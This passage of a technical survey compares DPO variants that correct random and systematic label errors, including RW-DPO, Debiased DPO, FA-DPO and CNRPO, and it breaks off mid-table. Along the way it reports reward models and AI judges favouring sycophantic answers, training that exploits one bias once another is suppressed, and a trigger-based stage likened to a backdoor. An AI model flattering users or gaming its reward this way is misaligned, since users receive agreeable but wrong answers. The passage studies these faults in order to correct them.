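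The unbiased DPO loss (UDPO) of Wang and colleagues corrects the predicted probability of the label instead of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Up to a constant, this loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded label when a share ε of labels flip. With the right ε and unlimited data, it is minimised at the margin that unflipped labels would give. Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, but they assume that annotators' true preferences are unanimous. When annotators disagree, overestimating ε can exaggerate the majority's preference. For example, if 73% of careful annotators prefer A and no labels flip, setting ε to 0.2 raises the learned preference for A to 89%.

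UDPO was tested on two datasets with random flips added to 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels. GPT-5 was the judge, and every method's settings were tuned. For Llama-3.2-3B, UDPO's average win rate against the model before preference training was 85.9%, compared with 84.7% for rDPO and 71.4% for DPO.

### Corrections that discount contradicted labels

DPO's gradient gives a pair with a margin of −3 about twenty times as much weight as one with a margin of 3. Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO) offsets this by giving each pair a relative weight of σ(m)^(1/β′), where β′ is set separately from β. At β′ = 1, this exactly cancels the twentyfold difference. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Dr. DPO averaged 85.3% with Llama-3.2-3B, close to UDPO.

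Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose a stricter requirement from robust statistics, that the loss be "redescending". This means that a label's influence falls to zero as the probability the model gives that label approaches zero. They prove that DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO all lack this property. They say Dr. DPO lacks it too, but this looks doubtful because its weight σ(m)^(1/β′) does tend to zero.

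Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies a flipped pair's pull by σ(m)^γ, where γ is a positive setting. The table compares the pull of one label under each loss. Its rows use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
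| UDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

UDPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO concentrate training on pairs whose two responses the model scores similarly. When a label contradicts the model's ranking, this protects the model if the label was flipped but slows its learning if the label is correct.

After training, a developer can use Hölder-DPO to rank the labels by σ(m), the probability the model gives to each, and to estimate what share are flipped. This assumes that a good model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. That is plausible when nearly everyone agrees about a pair, but if careful annotators split 60–40, even a perfect model gives a flipped label a probability of about 40%.

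ROPO combines a loss of this kind with filtering. Liang and colleagues add a bounded term to DPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[\ell(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

The setting α controls how strongly the loss discounts contradicted labels. After a round of training, ROPO discards the pairs with the highest losses (20% of all pairs in the main experiments) and trains again on the rest. To keep the discarded prompts, it has the model write new responses to them. It pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, always labels the original as preferred, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss.

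When 40% of the labels in the TL;DR summarisation dataset were flipped, Mistral-7B trained with ROPO had a win rate of 75.8% against the dataset's preferred summaries, compared with 49.6% for DPO and 52.6% for rDPO. ROPO also did better than DPO without added flips, with a win rate of 79.0% compared with 63.0%. Some of that lead may come from ROPO's new pairs, which teach the model to prefer the dataset's summaries to its own even if every original label is correct.

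*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to choose each pair's weight instead of fixing the discount in advance. The network learns to keep the language model's preferences the same when the prompt is machine-translated into Chinese and back, so the method needs no clean labels. With 20% of labels flipped on TL;DR, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped pairs. With 40% flipped on HH-RLHF, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished the two groups. A fixed weight of σ(m) did about as well in some settings, including TL;DR with 30% flipped.

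### Reversing suspected flips

Discarding a flipped label loses information, since its reverse is correct. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) therefore treats each label as possibly clean, flipped or tied. It standardises the margin m by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high result adds weight to "clean", a low one to "flipped" and one near zero to "tied". The training loss is then a weighted mix of ℓ(m) for the label as given, ℓ(−m) for the reversed label and a term that pushes the margin towards zero. Training starts with plain DPO, then applies the correction more strongly to pairs where one of the three states clearly has the most weight.

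Subtracting the average can make a pair count as evidence of a flip even when the model agrees with its label. For example, this happens to a pair with a margin of 1 if the average margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO won only 42.5% of comparisons on the benchmark MT-Bench. For a larger model, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 was only a quarter of a point when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

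Reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each pair its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1. The model's probability for the recorded label becomes

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. If every pair had the same weight, 1 − ε, the loss would match UDPO's up to a constant.

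With one free weight per pair, the model could explain away any label it disagreed with. RW-DPO prevents this with a penalty on u = −log w:

$$\rho(u) = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \le a\lambda \\[4pt] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda \end{cases}$$

Here a is a new setting, unrelated to UDPO's a. Full trust costs nothing, and even small doubts cost something, so most weights stay at exactly 1. The penalty levels off, so a complete reversal has a finite cost. The algorithm alternates between the weights and the model:

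1. Train with plain DPO and set every weight to 1. The likelihood would be the same if every label were reversed and every weight w became 1 − w, so this start points the model towards trusting the labels.
2. Calculate each pair's margin and divide it by a robust measure of the margins' spread. Call the result z. RW-DPO does not subtract the average, so z is negative only if the model disagrees with the label.
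3. Convert z to an agreement score t = tanh(z/2), which runs from −1 to 1. If t is zero or more, set the weight to 1.
4. If t is negative, calculate q = max(0, λ + (log w)/a) from the current weight and replace the weight with the smaller of 1 and q(1 − t)/(2|t|(1 + q)). If q is zero, the new weight is 0 and the label is reversed.
5. Train the model with these weights, using the original margins, and return to step 2.

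The first update lowers a weight only if z is below a cutoff of −c, where λ = eᶜ − 1. Luo and colleagues used c = 0.85 for their language model. Suppose a label has a margin of −3 and the spread is 1.5, so z = −2. At their settings, the weight falls to 0.66 after one update and settles at 0.64. The lower weight cuts the label's pull much more sharply, from 0.95 to 0.03, because the disagreement now has another explanation. No weight can fall below 0.54 at these settings, so the language-model experiment discounted suspected flips without reversing any.

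In a simplified linear model with a constant share of flipped labels, RW-DPO provably finds the right preference direction and most of the clear flips as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the first DPO fit already points in roughly the right direction, and it does not cover the settings used for the language model.

### A test with known flips

Luo and colleagues tested five methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, already trained on example conversations to follow instructions. They used 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random, and ran each method with three random seeds. They trained for two passes through the data at β = 0.01. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true rate of added flips, and used PLC-DPO's published settings. RW-DPO used plain DPO for the first 7% of its updates.

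A reward model then compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO models trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means a method did as well as DPO without added flips.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
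| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

DPO lost about 11 points as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. rDPO recovered some of the loss, but cDPO did worse than uncorrected DPO, as its double shrinkage would suggest. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stayed above 50% throughout. RW-DPO's apparent rise at 30% is well within the variation between runs (standard deviation 2.9 points).

rDPO probably fell behind partly for lack of data. At a 30% flip rate, by the formula above, the dataset is worth only about 3,200 clean pairs. The rate of added flips also understates the total error rate if some original labels were wrong. If 20% of them were, flipping another 30% at random would bring the total to 38%.

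The two best methods were stable only after the second pass. After one pass, RW-DPO's win rate fell from 48.8% without added flips to 31.6% with 30% added flips, and PLC-DPO's fell from 48.5% to 32.6%. Both methods use the model's own margins to assess labels, and these margins are still unreliable after one pass.

Neither method was good at finding the flips, even after two passes. RW-DPO down-weighted about 30% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the unflipped ones. With 10% flips, only about a quarter of the labels it down-weighted were flipped. PLC-DPO placed about 11% of its total weight on the opposite of the given label, but according to a calculation from the final model, this weight fell equally on flipped and unflipped pairs.

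### Why a corrected model can beat one trained on the original labels

One explanation for win rates above 50% is that the original labels were already noisy, so the corrections improved on them too. Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset with no added flips is not clean, and Liang and colleagues cite studies that put the noise in preference data at 20–40%. More direct support comes from Fujisawa and colleagues, who removed the pairs in HH-RLHF that Hölder-DPO had marked as mislabelled and found that several other training methods then produced better models.

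But noisy labels cannot easily explain the Qwen results on their own. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO even though it picked out the artificially flipped labels no better than chance. It might have been better at finding the errors that were already in the data, but there is no obvious reason why it would be.

A second explanation is that the new losses change how training proceeds, whatever the labels. Without added flips, RW-DPO led DPO by 11 points after one pass and by less than 3 after two, so part of its advantage seems to be faster learning. DPO was still improving during the second pass, and a third might have narrowed the gap further. A reward model also judged the answers, and the corrected models may simply have moved further towards the kind of answer it rates highly.

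Accuracy on held-out pairs does not settle the question, because the held-out labels presumably contain the same kinds of error as the original training labels, and a model that had learned to ignore those errors would lose accuracy. Without added flips, DPO agreed with 66.7% of held-out labels, RW-DPO with 65.1% and PLC-DPO with 64.0%, the reverse of their order by win rate. With added flips, cDPO had the highest average accuracy and the lowest win rate. Careful annotators could test the first explanation by relabelling a sample of the pairs that RW-DPO discounts without added flips.

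### What one annotation can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a detector knows the true margin d of a pair, and the pair's label is equally likely to be flipped or not. From that one label, even the best possible detector wrongly decides whether it was flipped with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers the less popular response is 50% when the two responses are equally good, 27% at a reward margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. On a close pair, some careful annotators therefore prefer the less popular response, and their labels are indistinguishable from random flips.

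Reversing suspect labels is more of a problem when flips are a minority. With a flip rate of 20% and a true margin of 1 in favour of A, only 40% of the labels for B are flips. The other 60% are real preferences, so reversing every label for B would introduce more errors than it removed. At a margin of 3, 83% of the labels for B are flips, so reversing them makes sense.

A detector can identify every flip in a dataset of n pairs only if the margins are at least about log n. For the 19,852 pairs in the experiment, that is 9.9, which means careful annotators would have to agree on every pair more than 99.99% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.

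Flipped labels are much easier to detect when only clear comparisons flip, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button on an easy pair. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, RW-DPO discounted 70% of the flips when they occurred only at margins of 1.5 or more, and 98% when the minimum margin was 4.5. Of the labels it discounted, 83% were flips in the first case and 94% in the second.

The limit affects cleaning a dataset more than training on it. rDPO and UDPO can learn the right average preference from enough similar pairs without identifying which labels were flipped. A developer who needs the correct label for a particular close pair has to ask more people.

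## Which corrections work when the bias is systematic?

Adding more annotators does not help if they all share a bias. Annotators who unintentionally overrate agreement produce the same labels as annotators who sincerely value it that much, so a loss function that corrected the first group's labels would also remove a real preference from the second group's.

Correcting systematic bias requires information beyond the biased labels. Existing methods use trusted labels for some pairs, records of the setting in which people labelled, assumptions about which labels are unreliable, examples of a known bias, or pairs written to differ in a single feature. Errors in this information can carry over into the corrected model.

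### Robust losses without outside information

RW-DPO, which gives each pair a reliability weight, relies on most labels being right and discounts those that don't fit the rest. But a systematic bias produces errors that are consistent with one another, even when they are a minority. Luo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a preference is a direction in a space of response features, and annotators favour whichever response lies further along it. Suppose the true direction and a biased one are 30 degrees apart, and the labels are wrong exactly where the two disagree. If the differences between paired responses are spread evenly over all directions, only one label in six is wrong, yet every label fits the biased direction. DPO then learns approximately the biased direction, and RW-DPO, which starts from DPO's solution, stays near it.

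Luo and colleagues also simulated labels that were more likely to flip when a comparison had more of a feature unrelated to the true preference. These errors shifted the learned direction on average when the features were skewed, but cancelled out when the features followed a symmetric bell curve. The table gives the angle, in radians, between the learned and true directions for skewed features.

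| Share of labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.645 | 1.016 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.278 | 0.427 | 0.647 | 1.016 | 0.592 |
| RW-DPO | 0.242 | 0.376 | 0.625 | 1.022 | 0.566 |

An angle of zero means that the model ranks every pair as the true preference would, and 1.57 (a right angle) means that the two directions are unrelated. If the pairs pointed evenly in all directions, the model would misrank a share of them equal to the angle divided by π. On average, that would be about 19% of pairs for DPO, 18% for RW-DPO and 5% with correct labels.

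Bias accounts for only part of DPO's error. Random flips at the same rates, with normally distributed features, gave an average angle of 0.383, because any flip reduces the amount of usable data. RW-DPO's small advantage also depended on outside information, since Luo and colleagues tuned every method on a separate set of correctly labelled comparisons.

### A small sample of trusted labels

If a developer can get reliable human labels for some pairs, comparing them with an AI judge's labels on the same pairs shows how the judge is biased. Xia and colleagues build this comparison into the loss. Their Debiased DPO uses N pairs that only the judge has labelled and n trusted pairs that have both a human label z and a judge's label ẑ:

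$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{AI}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{trusted}} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

Here ℓᵢ is DPO's loss on pair i, computed using the label in brackets. The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss on the judge's labels, and the second estimates how much those labels distort the loss.

In the example of the tired user, careful annotators choose the referral, A, 73% of the time, while a judge that adds a bonus of 1.5 for agreement chooses it 38% of the time. If the model's margin for A is 1, DPO's average loss is 0.936 with the judge's labels and 0.582 with the human ones. The trusted pairs provide an estimate of the difference, 0.354, and subtracting it gives the loss with human labels. The correction works at every margin, so the corrected loss is lowest at the true margin of 1 instead of the judge's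 −0.5.

Reversing a label changes DPO's loss by exactly the margin m. The correction is therefore zero on trusted pairs where the human and the judge agree, and on each of the others it lowers the loss by wm/n, where m is the margin for the human's choice. The gradient of this term with respect to m stays constant as m grows, so the method needs early stopping or some other limit to avoid overfitting the trusted pairs.

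The weight w corrects for differences between the two sets of responses. If the trusted pairs came from a different model, w is the probability of both responses under the model that generated the AI-labelled pairs, divided by their probability under the model that generated the trusted pairs. This ratio can become extreme for long responses. If the first model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the second does, the ratio for two responses of 200 tokens each is about 54.

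Xia and colleagues bound the reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best one:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert \hat w - w\rVert\right]\right)$$

The constant v measures how flexible the model is, ν is the rate at which the judge and humans disagree, ε is a lower limit on the probabilities and weights, and the last term is the error in estimating the weights. The middle term depends on ν/n, so a judge that disagrees with humans on 10% of pairs needs a quarter as many trusted labels as one that disagrees on 40%.

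In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. In a further test, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the cheap labels and one with 30 billion stood in for humans. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. Where there were results at two sampling temperatures, the table gives win rates at the lower one. Win rates are comparable only within a row.

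| Test | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO closed between 77% and 92% of the gap to correct labels when the flips were random, and 60% when they came from the weak judge. Only the weak-judge test resembles systematic bias, and there the larger Qwen model also judged the final answers, so the result measures how well the method recovers that model's preferences, including any biases. None of the comparisons includes a model trained on the trusted 20% alone, so they don't show how much the remaining labels contributed.

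Debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO) applies the same idea without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. During training, the model writes new responses and an AI judge estimates how often they would beat the reference policy's. DIPO then subtracts the judge's estimated bias. It calculates this bias from the trusted pairs, giving more weight to those that resemble the model's current responses. If the judge estimates a 70% win rate and its estimated bias is 8 percentage points in the model's favour, the corrected estimate is 62%. The remaining systematic error depends on the product of two errors, one in the judge's preferences and one in the estimated probabilities of the trusted responses, so it disappears if either is zero.

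DIPO's measured gains are smaller. On summaries with labels from two AI models that agreed 78% of the time, it won 79.0% of comparisons, against 77.6% for the same training without the correction. A version that gave the trusted labels extra weight won 82.4%. At a higher sampling temperature, an offline version of IPO with no bias correction won 74.6%, against 67.8% for DIPO and 73.1% for the weighted version.

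Both methods move the model towards the preferences of whoever supplied the trusted labels. If the judge gives agreement a bonus of 1.5 and the trusted annotators give it 0.5, the correction removes 1 and leaves 0.5. If the judge were unbiased, the correction would add the annotators' bonus of 0.5. This is a realistic concern for the dialogue experiment because its human labels came from HH-RLHF, whose annotators tended to prefer the more agreeable response. The most useful trusted labels would come from people with the time and expertise to check the answers.

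The sample may not need to be large if it focuses on pairs where the bias is likely to appear. Suppose the judge and the experts disagree on 20% of pairs in which one response agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. With 250 such pairs, the standard error of the judge's average bias is about 2.8 percentage points, small enough to detect a shift of 6 points. The same number of randomly chosen pairs might include only a handful in which a user states a false belief.

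### Adjusting for the setting

Some biases depend on where a label comes from. On Reddit, for example, an advice forum and a discussion forum may ask different questions and upvote different kinds of answer. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, treat such a setting as a confounder, a factor that influences both the prompt and the label. Their method, Causal DPO, aims to estimate which response people would prefer if the setting had no connection with the prompt:

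$$P(A \succ B \mid x)_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_u P(A \succ B \mid x, u)\,P(u)$$

The sum runs over the recorded settings u. Suppose labels from the advice forum favour A 80% of the time and labels from the discussion forum favour A 40% of the time. If 90% of the labels on this kind of question come from the advice forum, A wins 76% of them. If each forum supplies half of the full dataset, the adjusted preference for A is 60%.

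Le and colleagues insert the name of a setting into the prompt and average DPO's loss over several settings. For HH-RLHF, the settings are the annotators' two tasks, judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness. For Stanford Human Preferences, the team sampled four of 18 Reddit communities.

As written, however, the loss does not seem to make the adjustment in the formula, because it pairs every recorded label with settings drawn independently of the one the label came from. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the best fit for each setting is therefore the pooled preference, 76% in the example, which ordinary DPO would also learn. To make the adjustment, training would have to keep each label with its own setting, and the averaging over settings would have to come afterwards.

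Causal DPO did slightly better than DPO in most tests. Across three small models and two datasets, its agreement with held-out labels was 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points higher. Its win rate was 0.3 to 2.2 points higher in five of the six comparisons and 0.7 points lower in the other. The gains may come from training on several versions of each prompt. Higher agreement with held-out labels does not show that the method removed a bias, because those labels come from the same settings as the training labels.

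Le and colleagues assume that the records include every factor that influences both prompts and labels, and acknowledge that the correction is incomplete if one is missing. No reweighting of the settings would remove a bias that they all share, such as a general liking for agreement. The correction also depends on P(u), the weight given to each setting. When there are few settings, Le and colleagues weight them equally, which amounts to deciding that each group's preferences should count equally.

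### Predicting which labels are wrong

Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) calculate this probability with a logistic regression on three kinds of feature: the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model, and their implied rewards. If p is the model's probability for the recorded preference and ε is the estimated flip probability, the loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). RW-DPO would give the same probability to a label with a weight of 1 − ε.

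Training alternates between the regression and the language model, so neither needs trusted labels. Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the preferences in clean data, but only if the flip probabilities are accurate.

FA-DPO was tested with label flips that depended on features of the pairs. A randomly chosen logistic model scored each pair, and every pair that scored above a threshold had its label reversed. For Llama-3.1-8B with 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO agreed with 78.9% of the original test labels, compared with 65.0% for DPO, and had a win rate of 68.5%, compared with 56.1%. With 20% flipped, its win rate was only 2.2 percentage points higher than DPO's.

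These results show that FA-DPO can correct errors that depend on the content of a pair, as long as its features predict them. When Xu and colleagues added flips, they gave the method only length features, but the test was still favourable because those features had helped determine the flips. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, a smaller model's win rate was 66.9% with FA-DPO and 67.0% with DPO.

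The test also leaves out the most common form of length bias, in which annotators favour the longer response. FA-DPO's features do not depend on the order of the responses, so they include the absolute difference in length but not which response is longer. The regression can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ, but not that they are biased towards the longer response.

Suppose two responses are equally good and annotators choose the longer one 70% of the time. If p is 0.5, the expression in the loss is 0.5 for every value of ε, so no flip probability can explain the 70%. The model can fit these labels only by giving the longer response a higher reward, which is the bias the method should remove. A regression with order-dependent features could represent the bias, but separating it from a real preference for length would require outside information.

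Errors in the flip model can make the result worse than DPO's. If people disagree about long answers for good reasons, the regression may classify a minority's real preferences as mistakes and reverse them. Using implied rewards as features adds another risk. If a partly trained model has already learned to favour agreement, its implied rewards will conflict with the labels that favour correction, and the regression may learn to treat those labels as mistakes.

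### Subtracting a named bias

Developers often have a particular bias in mind, such as a preference for length. For this case, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) propose content-aware noise-resilient preference optimisation (CNRPO) in *One Goal, Many Challenges*. They assume that the dataset mixes true preferences with one or more named biases. For each bias, the developer supplies a smaller auxiliary dataset with many examples of it.

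The first stage trains the model on the auxiliary data using DPO, with a trigger phrase added to each prompt. The model learns to show the bias when the trigger is present, much as a model with a hidden backdoor would. The second stage trains on the main dataset without the trigger, but uses the triggered behaviour to account for part of each label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,h_\theta(x) - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}(x) + \alpha\,h_\theta(x+t)\big)\Big]$$

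Here h is the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, t is the trigger, and γ, β and α are settings. If there are several biases, the formula has one α term for each bias. The gradient excludes the α term, so training does not directly change the triggered behaviour.

If the triggered model already strongly favours the preferred response, the bias explains the label and there is little left to learn from the pair. For example, when the other terms cancel, an α term of 2 gives the pair a training weight of 0.12. If the label goes against the bias and the α term is −2, the weight is 0.88, about seven times as much.

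At the optimum, the terms in the inner brackets add up to the recorded log-odds. In the agreement example, the recorded margin for A is −0.5 and the bias contributes −1.5, so subtracting the bias leaves the true margin of 1. This works only if α has the right value. If α is a third of that value, the remaining margin is 0. If it is twice that value, the margin is 2.5 and the model avoids agreement too strongly. The labels cannot determine α because they do not determine the size of the bonus.

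Afzali and colleagues tested CNRPO on Llama-2-7B with UltraFeedback data in which 30% or 50% of the pairs were biased towards length. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers to 150 prompts with the model's answers before preference training.

| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Average tokens | Win rate, 50% biased | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
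| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 43.3% | 426 |
| cDPO | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |

CNRPO produced shorter answers than DPO and had a higher win rate. rDPO had the highest win rate in both tests but wrote the longest answers. AI judges often favour longer answers, so the table does not show whether rDPO won because its answers were better or because they were longer. With 150 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

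In a second experiment, the bias favoured harmful answers. A reward model gave CNRPO's answers average harmfulness scores of 2.5 to 2.9, compared with 3.2 to 4.0 for the other methods. When the data contained both biases, CNRPO had the shortest answers (324 tokens, against 380 for DPO) and the lowest harmfulness score (2.21, against 2.60).

The auxiliary data need to isolate the bias. If the long answers in the data are also more informative, the triggered model learns to prefer both length and information, and the second stage removes some of both preferences. If the examples contain only one form of the bias, such as repetition but not unnecessary background, the other forms remain. The method also does not correct biases for which the developer has no examples.

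### Pairs that differ in one feature

Edited pairs can isolate a feature more precisely. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used them to study five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each bias, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to increase the feature, then rewrote them again to remove it, so both versions contain any side effects of rewriting. Three people compared each pair, and the study measured four reward models and three AI judges against their majority choice.

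The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. The strong preference for lists was not necessarily an error, because people also tended to prefer them. Before any correction, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 13% of the list pairs, compared with about 41% of the sycophancy pairs and more than 50% of the jargon and vagueness pairs, which is worse than chance. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across the five features. The AI judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it only about half the time.

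A small imbalance in training data can explain some of the large preferences in reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind the reward models. When only one response used jargon, annotators had preferred it 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the jargon figure corresponds to a bonus of 0.18. But a reward model always picks the response with the higher score, so even this bonus decides every comparison between otherwise equal responses.

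To correct the reward models, the team took pairs in which neither response had the feature, added it to the rejected response and kept the original label. They then trained the models further on these pairs and some ordinary ones. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, though it did not fall for every bias.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
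|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Before the correction, the reward models preferred lists about as often as people did and preferred sycophantic answers less often than people. Every new pair put the feature in the losing response, so training pushed the models' preference for it below the human level. A developer could reduce this risk by measuring each bias first and adding pairs only where the model's preference is stronger than people's.

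The added pairs have the same form as DPO's training data, so a developer could include them directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the pairs only on reward models, so the size of their effect on a DPO model's behaviour has yet to be shown. The reward models' average scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed, which suggests the correction did little damage to their other judgements.

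The result again depends on the people who set the standard. If they prefer flattery, a model that matches them will be biased towards it too. The rewriting model can also introduce errors. For example, if it removes useful facts whenever it adds jargon, training will partly penalise missing facts, and will penalise jargon less than the developer intended.

### When correcting one bias increases another

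Several of these methods target one feature at a time, but features such as length, confidence and agreement tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one can lead training to exploit another, a failure they call reward bias substitution. Their main evidence is the reinforcement-learning experiment with a length penalty, described earlier.

As the length penalty increased, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words. However, the increase in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy, and some of that loss may have come directly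 from the pressure to write less, without any substitution.

They classify the possible outcomes of a correction by what happens to the true reward and to biases other than the target.

| | Other biases unchanged | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| True reward rises | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| True reward is unchanged | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| True reward falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

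Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot reliably show whether the correction will lead to success, improvement with a side effect, substitution or overcorrection. The usual correction measures how strongly the reward depends on a feature in that set and subtracts the dependence, so a test on the same set will no longer detect the bias. The policy then learns to write different responses, in which the features may be related in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can lead to any of the four outcomes depending only on the reference policy, even if the results on the fixed set are identical and the evaluator knows the true reward of every response in it.

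Published corrections show the same gap between tests and behaviour. When the team applied an existing length correction to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt on the AlpacaEval benchmark, four of the corrected models favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. In one case, accuracy on these problems fell by 3.6 points when the corrected model selected the best of several answers.

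Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases. Five showed a fall in true reward in at least one setting, including two whose methods the team had retested. Twelve reported improved behaviour but measured too few other biases to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure whether the trained model's true reward improved.

The proof shows that a fixed test can miss substitution, but it does not show how often substitution happens or that most corrections fail. The team demonstrated substitution in training with only one model and one crude penalty, and did not run the experiment with DPO.

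CNRPO and the edited pairs are the most vulnerable of these methods to substitution, because both target named features. The two-bias test of CNRPO measured length and harmfulness together, but not confidence or factual accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their correction on fixed pairs, so their results do not rule out substitution in a policy trained with the corrected reward models.

Debiased DPO and DIPO correct the whole difference between the judge's preferences and the trusted ones, so the developer does not have to choose which feature to correct. If the trusted sample covers the relevant responses, the model cannot simply exploit a bias towards confidence instead of one towards length, because the correction also includes the annotators' view of confidence. Debiased DPO uses a fixed set of responses, though, and the model may learn to write answers unlike any in the trusted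 sample. DIPO uses the judge's preferences on new answers during training, but still estimates the judge's bias from old trusted pairs.

A developer can check whether a correction has replaced one bias with another by comparing answers from models trained with and without it. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeating the test with at least two reference policies. Correctness needs an independent standard, because a judge biased towards confident answers could score a harmful change from long answers to overconfident ones as an improvement.

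## How is robustness to biased labels measured?

A training method is robust if errors in the labels change the resulting model very little. Researchers usually test this by training one model on the original labels and another on corrupted labels, then comparing the two. Their results depend on the measure they use.

The table applies several measures to the earlier example of the tired user. Response A, which recommends seeing a doctor, has a true reward 1 higher than response B, which agrees with the user that the tiredness is nothing. Each column describes the model that DPO would produce at β = 1 if the reference policy gave A and B equally often. The biased annotators and the biased judge both add a bonus of 1.5 for agreeing with the user.

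| Measure | Careful labels | 20% random flips | Biased labels |
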